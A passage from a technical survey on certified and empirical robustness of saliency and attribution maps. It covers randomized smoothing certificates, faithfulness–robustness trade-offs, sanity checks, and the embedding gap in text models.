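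A radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of images, and on 49% it was right with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Cohen and colleagues needed $\sigma = 1$ for a radius of 3. The classifier was then right on only 44% of images, and on 12% it was right with a certified radius of at least 3. They trained the underlying network on noisy images because an ordinary network may not recognise them.

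*Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, stresses that these guarantees concern additive perturbations. Ajalloeian and colleagues manipulated smoothed explanations with small rotations. The guarantees cover such a rotation only if the resulting change in pixel values fits inside the ball, and the change is usually far too large.

### A guaranteed overlap of the top pixels

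An attribution is a list of scores rather than a single label, so *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) extended the argument to any function whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The paper treats each score as the probability that a biased coin lands heads, so the average score over noisy copies of the image is also a probability. If $\bar h_i(x)$ is that average for pixel $i$, a change of length $\rho$ can move $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)$ by at most $\rho/\sigma$. For example, when $\rho$ is a fifth of $\sigma$, an average score of 0.9 stays between 0.86 and 0.93.

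Pixel $i$ therefore keeps its place above pixel $j$ if

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_i(x)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_j(x)\big) \ge \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}$$

If this holds between the pixels ranked $i$ and $2K-i$, at least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$. For example, let the highest average scores be 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, with $K = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. For $i = 2$, the second and fourth scores have a gap of $1.28 - 0.25 = 1.03$, so at least two of the top three pixels stay in the top three under any change of length up to 0.10. Suppose only one stayed. Then two other pixels would have entered the top three, and at least one of them must have ranked fifth or lower before. That pixel would now rank above one of the original top two, which the condition rules out.

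Averages over a limited number of noisy copies are only estimates, and the certificate has to allow for errors in all of them at once. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. At 95% confidence and with SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies, each average could be off by 0.395, so two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the error to 0.031, but SmoothGrad's certificates on ImageNet were still practically worthless.

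They therefore changed the explanation to Sparsified SmoothGrad, which takes the absolute gradients at each noisy copy, sets the largest fraction $\tau$ of them to 1 and the rest to 0, and then averages over the copies. A pixel's score is now the share of copies in which its gradient is in that top fraction. This version gave useful certificates on ImageNet, probably because a few extreme gradients no longer shrink all the other scores towards zero. A milder version, which kept some intermediate values but capped the top 1%, did almost as well, but it failed without the cap.

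Another theorem shows that the certificate guarantees a pixel will stay in the top $K$ if its median rank across the noisy maps is within the top $K/2$. This holds given a suitable $\tau$, many samples and a change much smaller than $\sigma$.

These certificates cover only tiny changes to an image. On ImageNet, Levine and colleagues set $\rho = 0.03$ for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is enough to change one value by about 8 brightness steps, or 58 values by one step each. An attack like that of Ghorbani and colleagues, which may change every value by 8 steps, can be about 400 times as large by the same measure.

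The certificate guarantees that a stated number of the computed map's top pixels are also top pixels in the exact average map for any image within this distance. This guarantee holds with at least 95% probability over the random noise. It does not cover the network's ordinary gradient map, and it does not fully cover a second computed map, which would have its own sampling error. Levine and colleagues used an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50, so the certified map averages gradients at noisy images unlike those the network was trained on.

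An explanation without a useful certificate can still resist attacks. For example, averaging the squares of the gradients certified at most 0.02% of the top pixels on ImageNet, but under attack on CIFAR-10 it was about as robust as the milder version of Sparsified SmoothGrad, and both did much better than SmoothGrad. The certificates understate robustness partly because the proofs are loose. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) derives a significantly tighter bound on the overlap, using a tool from privacy research that measures how much a small change in the input can alter a random output.

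### Cosine similarity and overlapping balls

Fan Wang and Adams Wai-Kin Kong tried to bound the cosine similarity of two maps in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*. They average an attribution $g$ over noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius $r$, so the smoothed attribution $h(x)$ is the mean of $g$ over the ball centred on the image $x$. If an attacker moves the image by less than $2r$, the old and new balls overlap. The overlap contributes equally to both averages, so only the two crescents outside it can make them differ. If $g$ is never longer than $M$, the averages differ by at most

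$$a = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}$$

where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ the combined volume of the crescents.

This step is correct, but the next one is not. With $c$ as the length of $h(x)$, Wang and Kong conclude that the cosine similarity is at least $c/\sqrt{c^2+a^2}$. They assume that the worst shift of $h(x)$ is perpendicular to it, but a shift that also shortens the vector can turn it further. With $c = 1$ and $a = 0.6$, a perpendicular shift moves $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.6)$, a cosine of 0.86. A shift of the same length to $(0.64, 0.48)$ gives a cosine of 0.80. The bound that does follow from their argument is

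$$\cos\big(h(x), h(x+\delta)\big) \ge \sqrt{1 - \frac{a^2}{c^2}} \quad \text{if } a < c$$

and there is no bound if $a \ge c$.

Both the theorem and its proof are wrong. Suppose the balls share two thirds of their volume, and $g$ is $(3, 0)$ in the overlap, $(0, 3)$ in the rest of the first ball and $(0, -3)$ in the rest of the second. The averages of $g$ over the two balls are $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and their cosine is 0.60, below the 0.75 that Wang and Kong's formula guarantees.

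The correction removes the guarantee from Wang and Kong's main results. An average of vectors no longer than $M$ cannot be longer than $M$, so $a < c$ requires the balls to share more than half of their volume. In high dimensions, even a very small move leaves the balls with little overlap. When $r = 3.5$ and the centres are 0.5 apart, the balls share only about 5% of their volume for a 784-pixel MNIST image and practically nothing for an ImageNet photograph. Their tables give lower bounds of 0.30 to 0.64 for MNIST and 0.17 to 0.30 for ImageNet, but all are for radii of at most 3.5 and changes of at least 0.5, so none of them is valid. A valid guarantee for a change of 0.5 to an ImageNet photograph would require a radius above about 144, which means noise with a standard deviation of about 0.37 per pixel value.

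Wang and Kong also tested their bound on MNIST. They attacked 200,000 images for each setting, and no similarity fell below the stated value. The bound passed this test even though it is invalid, which illustrates why attacks cannot replace a proof.

Their smoothing made explanations somewhat more robust in practice. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Integrated Gradients maps kept 47% of their top 1,000 values under attack without smoothing and 53% with it. Gradient maps improved from 34% to 39%, but unrelated maps would share about 33%. Smoothing did not consistently help networks that were already trained to be robust.

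### Certifying individual pixels

An overlap or a cosine similarity is a single number for the whole map, so it can't tell a user which pixels to rely on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They treat attribution as a form of segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image and compute an attribution map with any method.
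2. Label the highest-scoring $K$% of pixels 1 (important) and the others 0 (unimportant).
3. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies and count how often each pixel receives each label.
4. Certify a pixel's label if a statistical test shows that its probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) had already proved that labels with a probability above $\tau$ stay the same for every change shorter than

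$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

This is the two-class radius of Cohen and colleagues with $\tau$ in place of $p_A$. Anani and colleagues' default settings, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, give a radius of 0.10. They also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which need noise levels of about 0.25 and 0.33 at the same threshold.

A pixel certified as important therefore stays important in the smoothed map of every image within the radius. The smoothed map is based on the labels each pixel receives across noisy copies of the image, so the certificate does not apply to the map that the same method produces from the clean image alone. With 99.9% confidence, all certified labels of an image are simultaneously correct.

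That joint confidence makes the test much stricter than the threshold alone would. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, and the Bonferroni correction, which *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses, divides the permitted error rate of 0.1% equally among them. A pixel then needs the same label in at least 96 of the 100 copies, even though $\tau$ is only 0.75. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* prefers the slightly more lenient Holm correction, but found that the choice usually made very little difference.

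The strict test is also why Anani and colleagues could certify no pixels for any method at $\tau = 0.95$. If the true probability were exactly 0.95, all 100 labels would still agree 0.6% of the time, which is above the permitted error rate. Under the Bonferroni correction, a certificate at this threshold needs at least 346 copies.

### Which explanations can be certified

Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs:

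- Five methods pass information backwards through the network: the gradient, guided backpropagation (which keeps only positive gradients), Integrated Gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and LRP.
- Five methods combine the activation maps of a late layer: CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.
- Two methods hide parts of the image. Occlusion slides a patch across it, and RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighted by the network's score for each masked image.

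The experiments used ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but omitted LRP and CAM for ViT-B/16. They included only images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence, so results could differ for less clear-cut images.

For attributions to the input pixels, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels and LRP the second largest. The share was close to zero on ResNet-18 for the other four backward methods, including Integrated Gradients, because noise changes the ranking of pixels in their maps so much that almost no pixel keeps its label. Most methods did better when Anani and colleagues computed a coarse map at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged it to the size of the image. Larger radii require more noise, which lowered the certified share for most methods. On the vision transformer, RISE remained robust, but the activation-based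 methods did poorly even at the final layer.

The share of certified pixels also depends on $K$, because it includes pixels certified as unimportant. With $K = 10\%$, even a method that ranked the pixels at random for every noisy copy would label each pixel unimportant 90% of the time. This exceeds the threshold of 0.75, so with enough samples the whole map would be certified. With $K = 50\%$, random rankings would leave no pixels certified, so this setting is a better test.

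Anani and colleagues measured localisation on image grids like those of Rao and colleagues. The score was the share of pixels certified as important that lay in the correct image. LRP, RISE and Occlusion scored almost perfectly at $K = 10\%$. The plain gradient scored best among the backward methods at the default radius, but its score is based on very few certified pixels.

The certified changes are again small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 allows an attacker to change about 650 of the 150,528 values by one brightness step each, and a radius of 0.22 allows about 3,100 such changes. Conservative guarantees are a common problem. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, observe that existing certificates for the stability of attributions rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and still often guarantee little.

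The amount of computation depends on the attribution method, since each certificate needs about a hundred attribution maps. For LRP, this means about a hundred forward and backward passes. RISE uses 6,000 masks per map, so one certificate takes 600,000 forward passes. At the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported for ResNet-50, that would take about 11 minutes per image. For class labels, *RRISE*, which is unrelated to RISE, trains a second network to estimate the class probabilities in one forward pass instead of by repeated sampling, and converts them into cautious radii. Nobody has yet shown that this works for attributions, which need a probability for every pixel.

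The two most easily certified explanations were also among the least informative. On the convolutional networks, the gradient and guided backpropagation at the final layer had the largest shares of certified pixels, but they located the correct image in the grid no better than chance. Their maps showed almost the same grid pattern for every image, and noise could hardly change that pattern.

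## Robust explanations that are not faithful

The simplest way to make an explanation perfectly robust is to return the same map for every image. No attack can change such a map, but it contains no information about the model. The final-layer maps that were easy to certify came close to this. Robustness is therefore useful only if the map is also faithful, and researchers disagree about whether the two goals conflict.

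### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure for each property. Infidelity is the error one makes by using an attribution to predict changes in the score. If someone subtracts a perturbation $I$ from the input, the attribution implies that the score will fall by $I \cdot A(x)$. Infidelity is the mean squared error of this prediction:

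$$\mathrm{INFD}(A,x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I \cdot A(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The evaluator chooses the distribution of $I$, for example random squares of pixels to remove. Sensitivity is the Max-Sensitivity used in the comparisons above:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(A,x,r) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|A(y)-A(x)\|$$

A small function from the same paper shows how the two can interact. For two features with $a > b$, let $n$ be $a-b$ rounded down to a whole number, and let

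$$f(a,b) = \begin{cases} a - n/2 & \text{if } n \text{ is even}\\ b + (n+1)/2 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd}\end{cases}$$

The function is continuous, but its gradient alternates between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in stripes. Moving from $(20, 11.9)$ to $(20, 12.1)$ changes the score from 16 to 16.1 and the gradient from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The sensitivity of the gradient at radius 0.2 is therefore $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

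To compute the infidelity at $(20, 11.9)$, suppose a perturbation either lowers $a$ by 4 or raises $b$ by 4, with equal probability. The true scores are 14 and 18. The gradient predicts 12 and 16, so it is off by 2 each time and its infidelity is 4. Averaging the gradient over a wide neighbourhood gives about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which predicts both scores correctly. The table also includes a map of zeros and the same calculation for steps of 0.1.

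| Map | Sensitivity | Infidelity, steps of 4 | Infidelity, steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, (1, 0) | 1.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Averaged gradient, (0.5, 0.5) | about 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Zeros, (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0.005 |

The averaged map is more robust and more faithful than the gradient for large steps, where the gradient predicts no better than the zeros. Averaging makes the map worse for small steps, where the gradient is exact.

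The most faithful map therefore depends on how the input is perturbed. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest infidelity when the perturbations are vanishingly small steps in single features. When each perturbation sets one feature to zero, the best map gives each feature its leave-one-out occlusion score divided by its value. If the perturbation $I$ is Gaussian noise, the most faithful map is SmoothGrad with the same noise level, by the calculation that linked SmoothGrad to LIME.

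### Why robustness might cost faithfulness

The argument for a trade-off has four steps:

1. The faithful map at an image is the model's gradient at that image.
2. In an ordinary network, the gradient differs greatly between some images that look the same and receive the same class.
3. A robust map is nearly the same for both images.
4. A robust map is therefore wrong for at least one of them.

The triangle inequality shows how wrong it must be. Let $G$ be the faithful map, $D$ the distance between $G(x)$ and $G(y)$, and $e$ the distance between the robust maps $A(x)$ and $A(y)$. Then

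$$\|A(x)-G(x)\| + \|A(y)-G(y)\| \ge D - e$$

In the striped example, $D$ is 1.41 and $e$ is about 0 for the averaged map, so the map's two errors must add up to at least about 1.41. Each is about 0.71.

The inequality holds for any choice of $G$, so the dispute is about the first two steps of the argument. If the aim is to predict the effect of steps of 4, the faithful map is $(0.5,0.5)$ at both points, so $D$ is zero and there is no conflict. The second step of the argument depends on the model and fails if training has made the gradient change slowly.

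Yeh and colleagues also show that too much sensitivity can make a map unfaithful. If the attribution's prediction $I \cdot A$ jumps between two nearby inputs while the scores it should predict hardly change, the prediction must be wrong for at least one of the inputs. In the example, the prediction for a step of 4 jumps by 4 within a distance of 0.2, but neither of the two scores can change by more than 0.2. Their theorem then guarantees an infidelity of at least $\big((4-0.2-0.2)/2\big)^2 = 3.24$ somewhere within that distance, and the actual value is 4.

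In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out another drawback of limiting how fast the explanation map can change. A Lipschitz bound applies to every small change to the input, including those that alter the prediction, so the explanation stays nearly the same even when it should change.

### How much smoothing helps

Yeh and colleagues give conditions under which averaging a map over nearby inputs lowers its infidelity. With $k$ as the density of the noisy copies $z$ around $x$, and $A_k$ as the averaged map, they prove that

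$$\mathrm{INFD}(A_k,x) \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(A,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

The constant $C_1$ is small if the model responds similarly to $I$ throughout the neighbourhood. $C_2$ is at most 1 and is small if the errors of the unsmoothed maps have opposite signs and cancel. In the striped example, both are zero for wide averaging and steps of 4, and the gradient's errors are 2 in half of the stripes and −2 in the others. The paper states the theorem for $C_1$ up to 0.71, but the bound is negative, and so cannot hold, once $C_1$ exceeds 0.25. Averaging is certain to help only if $C_2 \le 1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$, and even then only compared with the average infidelity nearby, not with the infidelity at $x$.

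Yeh and colleagues averaged each map over 200 noisy copies and measured infidelity by removing random squares from the image. The table gives sensitivity and then infidelity, averaged over 50 images per data set, and lower is better for both. The gradient maps here are multiplied by the image. The last row shows the map with the lowest infidelity that they could compute for these perturbations.

| Map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
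|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 / 2.38 | 1.15 / 15.99 | 1.16 / 0.25 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.28 / 1.89 | 1.15 / 13.94 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 / 1.88 | 1.08 / 16.03 | 0.93 / 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged | 0.26 / 1.72 | 0.90 / 15.90 | 0.48 / 0.23 |
| Lowest infidelity | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 2.27 | 1.33 / 0.04 |

Averaging never increased sensitivity or infidelity. On ImageNet, it halved sensitivity but barely changed infidelity, and the most faithful map was also the most sensitive. Smoothing can therefore be harmless, but the most robust map is not necessarily the most faithful.

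Yeh and colleagues varied the radius of the noise used to smooth gradient maps on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0. As the radius grew, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Moderate smoothing therefore improved both measures, but further smoothing made the maps more robust and less faithful. The radius at which infidelity starts to rise depends on the perturbations used to define it, so a radius that works for one question about the model may be too wide for another.

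Lowering infidelity did not necessarily make the maps more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained two models on pictures that showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model relied only on the animal and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half the model used. Averaging lowered the infidelity of the gradient from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy only rose from 47% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. They were right 88% of the time with a map that minimised infidelity for removing either half of the picture. That map had an advantage, because its perturbations removed the same halves that people had to choose between. There were also only 32 answers for each kind of map.

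### Faithfulness as closeness to the gradient

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model has robust explanations "for free". If the model is not robust, they smooth it with a kernel, a function that weights nearby inputs. This makes the explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. They prove this for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures. They claim to be the first to introduce this trade-off, although *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had already derived one between the accuracy and robustness of saliency maps in 2021.

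Adversarial training does not always make the maps more robust, as measured by the overlap of top pixels. On SVHN, for instance, it lowered the overlap. Conversely, AAT made the maps robust on Restricted ImageNet without making the predictions robust.

The other half depends on how one measures faithfulness. According to Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to the distance from the model's gradient when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. The plain gradient then has an error of zero by definition, and smoothing can only increase it. This doesn't contradict the results of Yeh and colleagues, who measure the effect of larger changes to the input.

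Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, bound this distance. If the gradient has a Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ and the image has $d$ values, then

$$\|\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)] - \nabla f(x)\| \le \Lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\| \le \Lambda\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

The bound on the error grows with the noise, but the error itself does not always grow. For a linear model, the error is zero at every noise level. For a single ReLU, whose slope has no Lipschitz constant, the error is close to 0.5 just above the kink, however narrow the noise. Ye and Farnia use "stability" to mean that networks trained on different data give similar maps, and they state that stability in this sense does not imply robustness to attacks.

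More smoothing does not even guarantee more robustness. Tadesse and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on simple functions of three features, measuring robustness by the average squared difference between the maps of all pairs of inputs. For a sum of cubes, more noise made the maps less faithful without making them more robust. For a sum of exponentials, it made both properties worse. The averaged gradients explain why:

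$$\mathbb{E}\big[3(x+\varepsilon)^2\big] = 3x^2 + 3\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[e^{x+\varepsilon}\big] = e^{\sigma^2/2}\,e^x$$

For the cube, averaging adds the same amount to every map, so the differences between maps stay the same. For the exponential, it multiplies every map by the same factor, 1.65 when $\sigma = 1$, so the differences grow too. But the relative scores of the features, and therefore their ranking, don't change.

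Tadesse and colleagues prefer to choose the balance directly. Their method, POE, finds the maps that minimise a weighted sum of losses, such as distance from the gradient and differences between maps. For two inputs with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, a simple version minimises

$$\|A_1-g_1\|^2 + \|A_2-g_2\|^2 + \lambda\,\|A_1-A_2\|^2$$

The solution keeps the average of the two gradients and divides their difference by $1+2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ become $(0.75, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 0.75)$. The new maps are half as far apart as the original gradients, and the user knows how much less faithful they are. Tadesse and colleagues cite evidence that people audit models better with faithful explanations but answer "what if" questions better with robust ones, so the right balance depends on the task.

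Some of the disagreement also arises because some faithfulness tests use clean inputs and others use noisy ones. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tests a smoothing method called MeTFA on three kinds of image explanation. MeTFA slightly lowered some of the usual faithfulness scores but significantly raised scores that allow for noise. The paper suggests that unsmoothed maps may score well on clean images because they fit fragile features that the model uses on those images. If so, smoothing those features out of the map hides part of how the model works.

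### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues also take the gradient as the standard in their 2025 analysis of the complexity–faithfulness trade-off. With $\tilde f$ as the surrogate that a smoothed map explains, their explanation gap is

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

Many explanation methods never state their surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from the graininess of the maps. They split each map into regular patterns of light and dark, as one splits a sound into tones, and compute the average frequency, weighted by each pattern's share of the total power:

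$$\mathrm{EF}(A) = \int \omega\,S_A(\omega)\,d\omega$$

If half the power is in patterns that repeat twice across the image and the other half is in patterns that repeat ten times, the expected frequency (EF) is 6. The estimated gap is the difference in EF between a map and the plain gradient map. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, in units of 0.0001.

| Network and data set | EF, gradient | EF, SmoothGrad | Gap of SmoothGrad |
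|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional, softplus (β = 0.9), Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

Training with softplus made the plain gradient map less grainy than SmoothGrad could make the ReLU network's map, and left no gap. This is the strongest evidence in the analysis that simple maps can be faithful. It does not show how much softplus reduces accuracy, because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once the networks reached a set accuracy for each data set. Among the methods they tested on the two pretrained networks, Grad-CAM had the largest gap, 0.130 on ResNet50 and 0.041 on the transformer.

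EF misses differences such as a sideways shift, and it does not measure robustness either. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad have the same EF on ViT-B/16, 0.221, yet Myana and colleagues measured a Max-Sensitivity about nine times higher for Integrated Gradients than for SmoothGrad on a similar transformer. Part of that difference may come from the scale of the maps, but it still shows that EF is a poor guide to how a map reacts to changes in the image.

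### Changing the explanation or changing the model

Smoothing the explanation of a fixed model carries different risks from retraining the model. Take the earlier function $x_1 + 50x_2^2$, whose gradient is $(1,0)$ at one point and $(1,2)$ at a nearby point. A method that gave $(1,0)$ at both points would be robust but would hide the model's sensitivity to $x_2$ at the second point. If retraining produced the model $x_1$, $(1,0)$ would be the correct gradient everywhere. But it would not explain the original model's predictions, so it would not help someone investigating that model's past decisions.

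For a smoother model, the same gradient map can be both more robust and more faithful. If the Hessian's norm never exceeds $L$ in the region that the perturbations cover, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\nabla f, x) \le \frac{L^2}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|I\|^4, \qquad \mathrm{SENS}(\nabla f, x, r) \le Lr$$

Lowering $L$ therefore lowers both bounds. Yeh and colleagues derived similar bounds and tested the idea by comparing an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one.

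| Map | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, adversarial | Infidelity, ordinary | Infidelity, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Gradient, averaged | 1.82 | 0.13 | 1.88 | 0.35 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Lowest infidelity | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

Every number fell, perhaps partly because the network's scores changed less. If a network's scores all shrink to a tenth, infidelity shrinks to a hundredth without the explanation improving. Comparing each map's infidelity with the lowest on the same network can correct for this. The gradient's infidelity was 5.3 times the lowest value on the ordinary network and 6 times on the adversarially trained one, so by this measure the gradient did not become more faithful. The gradient's sensitivity of 2.32 also shows that the maps did not all have length 1, since two maps of length 1 can differ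 by at most 2. Shorter gradients may therefore explain part of the fall in sensitivity.

### Maps that ignore the model

A map can look convincing and stay steady without depending on the model at all. For example, a method that returned each pixel's brightness as its score would have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and would often outline the object. ART trains a network so that its gradient resembles the image. The resulting map can look much like the brightness map, but it correctly shows the retrained network's gradient. A reader cannot distinguish these cases by checking a robustness score or looking at the map.

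*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test for this, which replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change, so the brightness map would fail because it would stay exactly the same. Several methods produced nearly the same maps for the randomised network, so those maps could not have shown what the trained network had learned.

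Yeh and colleagues ran a milder version of this test on a pretrained ResNet-50, randomising only its final layer. The table shows the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation, with and without the signs of the scores. The last row again shows the map that minimises infidelity for removing squares.

| Map | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
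| Gradient, averaged | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Lowest infidelity | 0.13 | 0.28 |

When the maps were compared with their signs, all of them changed substantially. When only absolute values were compared, the gradient-based maps stayed similar even though the network could no longer classify images, and averaging made them slightly more similar. Some of this similarity is legitimate, because the earlier layers kept their trained weights and still responded to the same edges and textures. But the map with the lowest infidelity changed much more, which suggests that the absolute gradient maps depend heavily on the image and the early layers, and less on how the network reaches its decision.

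A map can pass the test without being faithful. For example, a method that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, since new weights would give a completely different map. If the method also ignored the image, it would be perfectly robust, because it would return the same map for every input to a given network.

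## Assumptions of the image methods that text breaks

The image methods assume that an input can change by a tiny amount, as a pixel can, but a writer can only keep a word such as "good" or replace it. Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) noted in *DARE* that the remedies for fragile explanations had all been developed for images, which are continuous, and that nobody had investigated how they transfer to text. The methods also assume that inputs keep their length and that similar inputs deserve similar explanations, and these assumptions cause difficulty in text too.

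### From words to numbers and back

A language model splits a text into tokens, looks up each token's embedding in a table, and then works only with these embedding vectors. Ivankay and colleagues write a text classifier as $F(s) = f(E(s))$, where $E$ turns the text $s$ into embeddings and $f$ turns the embeddings into class scores. The function $E$ is not differentiable, because there is no text halfway between two words. But $f$ is an ordinary differentiable network, so gradient methods explain $f$.

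The result is one score for every number in every embedding. With 4,096 numbers per token, as in Llama 3.1 8B, a text of 20 tokens gets 81,920 scores, which someone has to combine into one score per word. Let $e$ be a word's embedding and $g$ the gradient of the class score with respect to it. If $e = (1.0, 0.2)$ and $g = (2, -5)$, three simple ways of combining the numbers disagree even about the sign:

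- Gradient times input, $e \cdot g$, gives $2 - 1 = 1$, so the word supports the prediction.
- The plain sum of the gradient gives −3, so the word counts against it.
- The length of the gradient gives 5.4, which shows a strong influence but no direction.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, chose gradient times input because the gradient's length did much worse in their preliminary tests. For Integrated Gradients, summing the scores within each embedding preserves completeness. But sums can hide sensitivity. If the gradient is $g = (1, -5)$, gradient times input can be zero even though the class score is very sensitive to the second number.

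When a word consists of several tokens, their scores have to be combined into one. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda et al., 2022) averages them. Two tokens with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 then give the word 0.4, while a sum would give 0.8 and preserve completeness. Averaging also makes the word's score depend on how the model splits it, which a misspelling can change.

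Combining scores also weakens the link between curvature and robustness. If a substitution changes the embedding from $e$ to $e'$ and the gradient from $g$ to $g'$, the word's score under gradient times input changes by

$$e'\cdot g' - e\cdot g = e'\cdot(g'-g) + (e'-e)\cdot g$$

Low curvature keeps the first term small. The second term remains even in a linear model, whose gradient never changes. It is tiny when a pixel's brightness changes by a few steps, but it can be large when a word is replaced, because the new word can have a very different embedding.

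### Every nearby point is a valid input

Image methods consider all points within some distance of the input. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, point out that every such point is a valid image, but few points near a sentence's embedding are themselves embeddings of sentences. They call this mismatch the embedding gap.

An invented vocabulary with two-dimensional embeddings shows the problem:

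| Word | Embedding | Distance from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.2) | 0 |
| bad | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| great | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.6 |

A ball of radius 0.3 around the embedding of "good" contains infinitely many points but no other word's embedding. A proof that an explanation stays the same throughout this ball would therefore cover only the original text.

Casadio and colleagues measured this effect for predictions. They used 3,400 questions asking whether the other party is a robot and 989 medical queries, turned each sentence into a single vector, and trained a small classifier on the vectors. They drew a region around each vector and used a verification program to try to prove that the predicted class was the same everywhere inside it. They also generated rewordings of the sentences automatically and counted how many fell into any of the regions.

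| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical: proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around known rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

For the medical queries, the small cubes contained 10 of 11,209 rewordings. Casadio and colleagues warn that relying only on the share of successful proofs would give "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless results". The boxes did better than large cubes of similar volume, but the test favoured the boxes because it included some of the same kinds of rewording used to shape them.

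The embeddings of individual tokens are also far apart. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,096 sampled tokens with the rest of the vocabulary in each of eight language models. Over 94% of pairs were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. The average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour ranged from 0.23 to 0.49, and was 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B. Two embeddings scaled to length 1 with a cosine of $a$ are $\sqrt{2-2a}$ apart, which is 1.15 for Llama's average, so the distance to the nearest other token is typically greater than the length of the embedding itself.

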